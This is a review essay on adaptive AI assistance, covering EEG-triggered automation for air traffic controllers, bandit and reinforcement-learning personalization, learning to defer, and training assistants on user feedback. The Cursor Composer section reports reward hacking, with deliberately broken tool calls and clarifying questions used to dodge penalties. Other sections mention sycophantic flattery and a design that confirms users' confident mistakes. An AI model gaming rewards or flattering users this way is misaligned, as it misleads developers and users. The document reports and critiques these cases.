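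The study also can't show that the timing of the help mattered, because no group got help at random times or had the simplified display on throughout. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling would make it quicker to find at any time. Aricò and colleagues argue that constant help could leave controllers with too little to do, which may well be true, but they did not test it.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) later tested adaptation for people with too little to do. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers supervised highly automated traffic for 45 minutes at a time. People who only supervise tend to lose attention and may be slow to take over when the automation fails, so the system reversed the usual rule and reduced the automation when an EEG index showed that a controller's vigilance had dropped. Controllers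 then accepted aircraft and resolved conflicts by hand, watched a larger sector and answered questions about the traffic. The system chose the level of automation every five minutes, so it could not switch rapidly.

The average vigilance index was 0.51 with adaptive automation, compared with 0.42 in a session of constant high automation. The share of time that the system classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. Vigilance still declined over the adaptive session, but by 21% instead of 50%. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner. Their ratings of workload and mind-wandering did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

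We don't know whether the controllers would have controlled traffic better. The abstract refers to performance measures, but the researchers explain in the discussion that they could not measure performance because the automation did almost everything. They also calibrated the vigilance index by labelling the first five minutes of a dull 15-minute session as vigilant and the last five as not vigilant. A classifier trained this way may partly detect how active people are, and controllers who have just been given more work will be more active. A stronger test would be to have the automation fail without warning and measure how long controllers took to notice.

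Di Flumeri and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with automation that changes at random. They expect random changes to reduce the loss of vigilance too, but less effectively than changes triggered by EEG. If random changes worked nearly as well, a timer could trigger them and users wouldn't need to wear an EEG cap.

The two air traffic experiments also had different measures of success. In Toulouse, the researchers wanted to lower workload during heavy traffic. In the vigilance experiment, average workload ratings rose from 38 to 43, and the researchers welcomed the increase as a sign that controllers were more involved, although it was not significant. Designers therefore can't use a workload index to judge whether help is working unless they also know whether the person has too much or too little to do.

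### Informing people and letting them decide

An assistant can also measure workload and let people decide how to respond. In *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) built a display for two pilots that showed each pilot's workload as low, medium or high, with a graph of the last five minutes. It also showed a warning if one pilot's workload was high while the other's was low. The pilots then decided whether to move a task from one to the other.

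This partly answers Rouse's objection that people who need help are too busy to ask for it, because the less busy pilot can see the problem and offer to take over. It may also make the conversation easier, since pilots are sometimes reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, and a display can show the overload without either pilot having to accuse the other of struggling.

Six men tried the display in a flight simulator. Each worked with a partner who, unknown to him, was a member of the research team. With the display, the time the pair spent with unbalanced workload fell from 190 to 125 seconds in one division of tasks and from 212 to 161 seconds in the other. Participants made an average of 3.7 correct requests to share a task out of four opportunities in each trial, up from 2.2. Performance on the tasks themselves did not change significantly. The researchers had not expected it to,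 and mainly wanted to know whether watching another display would make it worse. They suggest that balanced workload would reduce errors and fatigue over longer periods, but the 15-minute trials were too short to test this.

The result is also a best case, because the display took its workload values from the settings of the simulated tasks and so had none of the errors of a real classifier. Participants always did the trials without the display first, so some of the improvement in sharing may have come from experience with the partner, even though they had practised for a long time beforehand.

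A system can also use people's trust to decide when to show such information. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) monitored whether people relied on an AI when they should not have. In their experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, and could either let the drone inspect a stretch automatically or do it themselves. The drone's reliability changed with the weather, so people who had good reason to rely on it in clear conditions might continue to do so in bad ones, when they shouldn't. When people's choices suggested that they trusted the drone too much, the system showed them a simple cue to reconsider. These cues significantly improved how well people's trust matched the drone's reliability when they had been trusting it too much.

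This loop needs no sensors on the body, because the person's choices between the drone and manual inspection provide the signal. It may also be less likely to oscillate. Hiding alerts lowers workload only while they are hidden, but a person who has learned that the drone is unreliable in bad weather can remember this after the cue disappears. However, the system needs a good estimate of its own reliability and some idea of how well the person would do alone to distinguish excessive trust from a sensible decision to rely on the drone. That information is available in a simulator, but it may not be available for an AI that gives confident wrong answers.

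### Assistants that react to behaviour

Most office and consumer assistants have no access to brain signals, so they too have to base live adjustments on what people do. The inactivity timer in Luo and colleagues' puzzle experiment was a simple version of this, and people ended up with less money when they had it than when they had no AI at all. Inactivity is a poor trigger because people stop moving both when they are thinking and when they are stuck. A writing assistant that makes a suggestion whenever the user stops typing has the same problem, and each unneeded suggestion interrupts the user.

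The trust-aware robot arm that Chen and colleagues tested improved team scores, but a robot that always began with the plastic bottles, without estimating anybody's trust, might have achieved much of the same improvement. As in the drone experiment, a good fixed policy can be hard to beat. Akash and colleagues included fixed displays in their armour game, and adapting did not beat all of them.

The newest work in air traffic control has not yet made these comparisons with enough people. Four controllers tested the CODA prototype, which was enough to find design faults but far too few to measure a modest change in performance. A larger trial would need to compare the prototype with no help, with constant help, and with help given at the same times another controller received it. If constant help worked as well as the prototype, controllers could get the same benefit without wearing sensors.

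## How can an assistant learn which help suits which person?

A display that helps one air traffic controller may hinder another. An assistant can learn which help suits whom by giving people different kinds of help and recording how they perform. But most people make too few recorded decisions for reliable comparisons, and those who make many may change over that time.

### Trying out forms of help

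A simple method for this is the contextual bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can find out which of several machines pays best only by playing them, and will spend some coins on bad ones. "Contextual" means that the best choice depends on the situation.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a contextual bandit that learns a separate policy for each person. Modiste records the features of a case, such as an image or the text of a question, then chooses a form of help, which may be nothing, a model's prediction, or a summary of what other people answered. After the person answers, it checks whether the answer is right and updates its estimate of how often this person makes mistakes on such cases with that form of help. The more successful of two versions made this estimate by averaging the person's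 errors on the most similar earlier cases.

A bandit also has to explore, which means sometimes choosing help that does not look best so far. Suppose a user would answer correctly 80% of the time with explanations and 70% of the time with recommendations. By chance, the user gets the first question with an explanation wrong and the first with a recommendation right. An assistant that always picks the form with the better record will never show an explanation again. A common remedy is to add a bonus for forms of help that the assistant has seldom tried:

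score = s/n + c/√n

Here n is the number of similar cases in which the assistant gave this help, s is how many of them the user got right, and c sets how much the assistant explores. With c at 0.5, recommendations that led to 70 correct answers out of 100 score 0.75, and explanations that led to 6 out of 10 score 0.76. The assistant therefore gives an explanation next. If the user then makes a mistake, the score for explanations falls to 0.70 and the assistant goes back to recommendations.

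An assistant that explores will sometimes make that mistake. It hardly matters in a quiz, but it could in a hospital or a control room. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) adds human oversight to the bandit to address this danger. A designer can also restrict exploration to forms of help known to be safe.

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people, 30 of whom sorted 100 pictures of animals. The researchers had degraded some kinds of picture for the model and others for the human consensus, so no single form of help was best throughout. Over the last ten pictures, people made significantly fewer mistakes with the better version of Modiste than with any fixed form of help. The test favoured Modiste because the researchers built in the differences it had to find. It was also small, with only five people using each version of the system.

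The other 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. Modiste did no better than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better when they saw that answer. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, which was weak at mathematics. With today's much stronger models, even fewer people would do better alone on questions like these, so personalizing would help less.

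### Starting from other people's data

Sixty questions on four topics, with two forms of help, leave only seven or eight answers for each combination. An assistant can make up for this by starting from the average of earlier users and giving the new user's own results more weight as they accumulate:

estimate = (n × own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of the user's own cases and k is how many cases the group average counts for. Suppose people in general answer 70% of questions correctly with explanations, and k is 20. A new user who gets two of the first five right has a rate of 40%, but the estimate is 64%. If the user is still at 40% after 100 questions, the estimate has dropped to 45%.

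A group average is a poor guide to unusual people. Bhatt and colleagues used data from real participants to simulate people who needed different help with different kinds of picture. A policy chosen by majority vote from ten earlier users left these simulated people's error rate 15 percentage points above the best achievable, compared with 8 points for the better personal policy. Smaller groups may be a good compromise. *Adaptively Grouped Contextual Bandits for Heterogeneous Human-AI Decision Making* describes a bandit that pools data from similar people doing similar tasks to decide how many possible answers to show each person. A shorter list is easier to use but more likely to omit the right answer.

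### When help now affects later work

A bandit treats every case as separate, but help can change the person who receives it. For example, showing the answer may make today's decision correct and leave the person no better prepared for tomorrow's. Full reinforcement learning takes this into account by valuing the state that follows each action. One method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for the long-run value of giving help a in state s. After each decision it adjusts the entry:

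Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward is r, the next state is s′, and the maximum is the value of the best help available in that state. The part in brackets is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and α sets how far the entry moves. If γ is 0, the next state has no effect and the method becomes a bandit.

Q-learning can train a policy offline, from a log of past decisions, so nobody has to use a half-trained one. Designers can also inspect the finished policy before anyone uses it. But the log has to contain different forms of help given in similar situations, preferably assigned at random, so that the effect of the help can be separated from the effect of the situation.

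Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) collected a suitable log from 142 people for *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Each question described a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible, and asked which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. The AI either gave no help, gave an explanation alone, gave a recommendation with an explanation, or offered a button that revealed both. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

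The researchers described each situation by five features:

- whether the person likes thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition, which they measured with four survey questions
- the person's score on three unaided questions at the start
- the consideration that decided the question, such as safety or the fictional person's goal
- the person's record so far on that consideration
- whether the AI was right

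These features give 64 possible states. With four forms of help, that makes 256 entries to estimate. The log held 3,408 decisions made with one of these forms, or about 13 per entry.

From the same log, the researchers trained one policy for accuracy and another for human learning. The accuracy policy's reward came from the current answer (γ = 0). It mostly showed recommendations or explanations when the AI was right and withheld help when the AI was wrong. The learning policy's reward came from later questions people answered without help (γ = 0.99). For people with a low need for cognition, it often gave explanations without recommendations, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

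In the first experiment, 316 people used one of these policies or got a recommendation and explanation every time. The second experiment, with 964 people, added constant explanations, random help, and a policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight. In both experiments, the accuracy policy led to more correct answers than any non-adaptive form of help. It also produced some complementary performance. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% right with it, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

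This is less impressive than it looks, because the policy's inputs included whether the AI was right. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so an assistant with that information could recommend the other set whenever its first choice was wrong and never make a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this input is unrealistic. An announcement by Harvard's engineering school describes the system as accounting for the AI's confidence, but a real model can be confident and wrong. The accuracy policy also had γ set to 0, which made it a bandit trained offline, so its success is not evidence that planning ahead helped.

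The policy that did plan ahead had weaker results. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy than after using the accuracy policy, but no better than after constant recommendations. People with a high need for cognition learned about equally well with every policy. In the second experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any other for either group. That experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, which may have left people too little time to learn. In a revised version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers add that they know of only one form of help shown to teach people, and in only one study. The learning policy may therefore have had no form of help to choose from that teaches well.

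In the log, people with a high need for cognition clicked a button to see the AI's advice 52% of the time, and the others 21%. For many users, offering help on request is therefore almost the same as offering none.

### Five months in Taipei schools

Most of this evidence comes from online volunteers who took part for less than an hour. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works, of which only 11 observed people over more than one episode. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare field trial. Students at ten high schools in Taipei studied Python programming for five months in 2025, all with the same lessons and the same AI tutor. Software picked the difficulty of each practice problem for a randomly chosen half of the students, while the other half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

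The software modelled teaching as a POMDP in which the hidden state was the student's initial skill, learning speed and highest achievable level. It first estimated this state from a survey and from data on students in an earlier pilot, which spared new students a long period of trial and error. It then updated the estimate after each problem, using a language model to assess how many serious attempts the student had made and how productively the student had talked with the tutor. To choose the next problem, it simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the first problem in the best one.

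The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group on the final exam, which students wrote by hand without devices. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive group completed about as many problems as the other group, and the researchers attribute its gain mainly to extra time and effort on each problem. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students, mainly because it excludes those who dropped out or seemed to have cheated, but drop-out rates were similar in the two groups.

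The trial is good evidence that adapting the difficulty worked better than a fixed sequence in a real course. It does not show that the reinforcement learning or the analysis of conversations was necessary, because no group followed a teacher's rule of thumb, such as giving a harder problem after a quick success. Such a rule might have produced much of the same gain.

### Letting the person decide the case

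In learning to defer, the system chooses who makes the decision. It handles most cases itself and passes a case to a person when

P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(model is right on this case)

A person's overall accuracy is not enough to apply this rule. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time overall should not get a type of scan that she reads correctly 60% of the time and the software reads correctly 80% of the time.

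*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the usual way to train such a system. A network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training strengthens the output for the correct answer, and also strengthens "defer" when the person got that case right. This requires records of the person's answers to many cases with known correct answers, which few workplaces have. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists methods that need fewer answers from each person or can adapt to somebody new. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that learns whom to ask while it is asking people. In a test with three groups of people who had labelled images, it learned to send images to the more suitable groups.

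A person's past record can mislead an assistant when their performance changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They built systems that also take into account how long a person has been working and, in one version, whether their recent answers were right. In simulations based on the accuracy of three real image labellers, these systems were about 1 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The version that used recent answers gained about as much when the researchers replayed the labellers' actual answers, although for one labeller the gain was too small to be sure of. The new systems also did better with simulated people who improved with practice.

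Most of the gain came from knowing the time. Withholding all information about whether the labeller's recent answers were right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, because each labeller's accuracy changed on the same schedule in training and testing. This information helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. For people who tire at predictable hours, a timetable may therefore work nearly as well as constant monitoring. It would also avoid the danger, raised by Mou and colleagues, that employers could use records of each person's mistakes to monitor their workers.

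A system that relies on recent answers is also limited because it can observe a person's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. It has to send her an occasional case to find out, just as a bandit algorithm has to explore.

Assigning each case entirely to either the person or the model can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this in a simulation where each has half the relevant information. Even with a perfect rule for choosing between them, neither can solve a case that requires both halves. For example, a scan may be worrying only when combined with something the patient told the doctor. A system can instead share each decision, as in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), where software removes some of the options and the person chooses from the rest. In an experiment,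 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. Those who had this help scored about 30% higher than people without it and just over 2% higher than the AI alone.

### Agreeing with people who are confident

When the person always makes the final decision, good advice is useful only if the person follows it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore advice when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with probability

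r = 1 − d

where d is how often the AI disagrees with them on cases where they are confident. Suppose a doctor is confident about half of her cases and right on 90% of those, but right on only 50% of the others. A model that is always right on the first half will disagree with her on 10% of those cases, so she follows its advice on only 90% of the difficult ones. If that advice is right 80% of the time, she gets 77% of the difficult cases right. A model that repeated her confident mistakes would keep her full trust and raise this to 80%. On these assumptions, the team does better if the AI leaves some mistakes uncorrected.

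One model can't easily do both jobs, so Amin and colleagues train two. The aligned model learns to predict people's judgements where they are confident, and the complementary model learns the correct answers where people are not. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure the person's confidence, which is hard. If the models' confidence is accurate to within a margin ε, and some other conditions hold, the team's accuracy is at most ε lower than it would be with perfect knowledge of when the person was confident.

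For a simplified version of the problem, they also prove that two models reduce the average loss, a measure of error, by at least

κμp(1 − p)D² / 2

compared with the best single model. Here p is the share of cases where people are confident, D is the distance between the two models' best settings, and μ is how quickly the loss grows as a model moves away from them. The last symbol, κ, is 2α − 1, where α is people's accuracy when confident. The guaranteed gain is largest when people are confident about half the time. It falls to zero if their confident judgements are no better than coin tosses.

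The test used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The simulated people, based on 4,644 real answers, were right 65.1% of the time without help.

| Training of the AI | AI alone, % correct | Simulated person with AI, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| To agree with confident people | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| To complement unsure people | 61.0 | 70.0 |
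| One model for the team's accuracy | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two models with switching | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 9% is a rise from 69.1% to 75.1%, or six percentage points. But the two-model system alone was right 82.6% of the time, so the team would have been more accurate if it had let the system decide everything. Agreement may not be the reason for the gain, because the two-model system gave much more accurate advice than any of the single models, and the comparison did not include a pair of models trained only to be correct.

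The design can also be criticized for misleading people. When a doctor is confident and wrong, the aligned model will tend to confirm her mistake. This does no harm in the formula, where confident people never change their minds. But real people sometimes do when a colleague disagrees, and a second opinion may be most valuable in those cases.

Agreement can also make people too sure of themselves. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure that a patient has a disease, and an independent system that is right 80% of the time agrees. By Bayes' rule, she can now be 94% sure. If the system has only predicted what she would say, she should still be 80% sure, even though she sees the same message on her screen.

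Amin and colleagues reasonably argue that a correction nobody acts on is useless, and that a few unwelcome ones may lead people to ignore advice they need. But the assistant gains the doctor's trust by imitating her on cases where she is confident, and she then applies that trust to its advice on cases where she is not. That trust has little to do with the quality of the advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people who trusted the AI more also tended to accept more of its wrong advice.

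A more honest design would give no advice when the person is likely to be confident, unless the system has strong evidence that the person is wrong. In Amin and colleagues' formula, only disagreement lowers trust, so silence might protect trust about as well as agreement does. They did not include a silent system in their comparison.

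## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' reactions?

In the experiments on personalized help, people mostly answered questions with known answers, so an assistant could learn from whether they were right. Most emails, reports and computer programs have no answer key, so developers train assistants on implicit feedback such as accepted suggestions, edits and follow-up messages, and sometimes on small reactions such as a heart. Training on these signals has clearly changed how users react, but companies usually measure success with the same kinds of reaction, so it is less clear how much the work itself improves.

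### The price of a rejected suggestion

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, explain how Cursor turns the reactions into a reward. In simplified form, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

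0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so silence is better.

With these numbers, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. That ratio is a judgement about how much a bad suggestion distracts a programmer, which data on acceptances cannot settle. If Cursor thought a rejected suggestion did as much harm as an accepted one did good, it would use 0.5 and −0.5, and the threshold would rise to 50%. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size, presumably because the model could otherwise get more reward by splitting a long function into several small suggestions.

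Cursor adjusts the model with a policy gradient, a method that estimates how small changes to the model's weights would affect the average reward, J:

∇J = E[r × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do it, and r is the reward. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many requests. For each request, the software works out which changes to the weights would have made the model's action more likely, then multiplies them by the reward. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely in similar situations, and rejected ones less likely. If programmers accept exactly one in four suggestions of some kind, one reward of 0.75 cancels three of −0.25 and the model stays as it is.

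The formula averages over what the current model does, so training needs fresh data. After an update, the logs come from the previous model. They contain too many of the suggestions that the new model has learned to avoid, and no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update, a process that takes one and a half to two hours. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which uses mouse and eye movements as feedback, has the same limitation, since each round of training requires showing the model's new answers to people. Collecting new reactions for every update is hard for almost anyone except a company with millions of requests an hour.

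The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, still accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions. Cursor reported these figures itself, and they don't measure whether the accepted code was correct or easy to maintain.

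### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

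Coding agents usually learn in simulated environments, where software can check whether a program runs. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate the user, who is much harder to simulate than a computer. But data from real sessions is noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of it to see any progress, even when all of it is fresh.

In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These changes are small, and the post gives no margins of error. Cursor also made the measurements itself, and users' behaviour is an imperfect guide to quality, since an edit can survive because nobody has read it and a user who gives up on the agent sends no complaint. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course that describes the system, gives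 keeping an edit and sending a dissatisfied message as examples of the signals that Cursor turns into rewards. If so, the first two results show improvement on roughly what the training rewarded, which is weaker evidence than improvement on a separate measure of code quality.

The training also produced two reward hacks. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A valid call then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and effectively earns 0. The missing examples were disproportionately bad ones, as with the ratings that busy air traffic controllers skip. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

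In the second hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. This hack was harder to recognize because a good programmer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than editing, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized.

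Both hacks relied on an action that carried no penalty. In Tab, a reward of zero for silence keeps poor suggestions off the screen, which works because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion. But an agent asked to fix a bug should be penalized for doing nothing, because the user needs the bug fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but users who are trying to finish their work will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is reasonable for hacks that annoy people, but users' objections give no protection against hacks that please them, such as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025. Catching a hack also depends on the company monitoring the right metric, since a fall in the editing rate revealed the second hack.

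### Hearts for a chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a message a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train a language model. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to users coming back. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that a new user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of that user still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return.

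Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers could not wait for users to react to each new answer. They first trained a reward model, which predicts how likely a message is to get a heart, on a million examples. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users never react to anything. The predictions were still useful in aggregate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

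The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
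| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score, which comes from a model of expert annotators' judgements, fell by 16%. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%. That range assumes every prompt is independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

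People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and their tone became more cheerful. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

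Hearts also lack some of the information a developer needs. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because few users like being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This would keep helpfulness from falling too low, but they did not test it.

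### Learning from edits

The developer can learn from a heart or a rejection that an output was good or bad, but not what would have been better. When programmers edit a suggestion, or ignore it and write their own code, the developer can see what the model should have written.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea for CodeBuddy, a coding tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use every day. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor, then tracks what the programmer writes between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software treats whatever is now in the gap as the correct completion. A language model trims it to the part that would have been useful at the time, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The developers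 then train the completion model to produce this text directly.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the new one, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own staff. The share of all new code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. If the number and length of suggestions had stayed the same, this share should have grown more. As with Cursor's Tab, much of the gain in acceptance may therefore have come from showing fewer or shorter suggestions.

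Teaching the model when to suggest nothing was again a problem. Sometimes it shouldn't offer a completion, for example when a programmer is deleting code, and the training data have to include such cases. But this pattern is easy to learn, and too many of these examples made the model less likely to suggest anything. With 50,000 examples, one empty case for every ten others worked best. Dong and colleagues also point out that the code programmers end up with isn't always good. A programmer with a deadline may settle for a quick fix, and the system will treat it as the correct answer.

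*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train an assistant on users' edits. Suppose an assistant drafts a 100-word email and the user changes 20 of the words. The assistant can learn to imitate the edited email. It can also learn from comparing the two versions, since the user evidently preferred the edited one. Or the 20 changes can count as a penalty that the assistant learns to reduce.

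The best choice depends on how people edit. If they fix everything they dislike, the final text is worth imitating. If they fix only the worst sentence and send the email anyway, the result is better than the draft but may still be far from what they wanted, so it is safer to treat the edit as a preference for the final text over the draft. Misra and colleagues tested this with language models acting as users. The simulated users corrected everything that broke their hidden preferences in some of the training data, and only part of it in the rest. The table shows how much editing the assistant's later work needed relative to its length, so lower numbers are better.

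| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

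As expected, imitation worked fairly well for summaries when the edits were complete and hardly at all when they were partial. Training on preferences alone made one kind of summary worse than no training. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition before scoring. The last method uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the three trained models based on the amount of editing. Its worst-case shortfall was the smallest, but only negligibly smaller than that of training on imitation and preferences together. The researchers did not try using reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing directly, which they considered hard to implement.

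### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users usually reply to an answer rather than edit it, and the reply often explains what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on such replies without ratings or a reward model. A language model can usually correct itself after a complaint, so the method trains it to answer as if it had seen the complaint in advance. This is called self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

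In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for one word. The software now goes through the original answer and computes for each token

A = log [P(token | conversation and the user's reply) / P(token | conversation)]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but would give it only 5% after reading the objection. A is then about −2.5, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 90%, A is about 0.25, and training makes it slightly more likely. When the user changes the subject, for instance by asking for 27 × 4, the reply has little effect on these probabilities, A stays close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.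 A heart gives the whole message one score, but this method can separate the part of an answer that was right from the part that wasn't.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations selected for signs of feedback. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, raised its win rate on this test from 49.3% to 51.9% and its score for following precise instructions from 83.9 to 85.0. A smaller Qwen3 gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult mathematics and coding questions. When the researchers trained the larger model on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and it also lost a little on those questions.

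The answers in these conversations came from older OpenAI models, so the data were far from fresh in Cursor's sense. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the training, but the training still helped. By contrast, ordinary imitation of the same logged answers cut the smaller model's win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Cursor has since used a similar technique to train a later model, Composer 2.5. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after the model calls one that doesn't exist, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

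A reply may also concern only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference, which Meta or OpenAI should not apply to everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort critical replies from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as applying to all users who asked the same question. For those replies, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it had the user's reply and 70% when it did not. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the reply and 26% without. These fix rates are rough, because a language model decided what counted as fixed and human annotators agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations.

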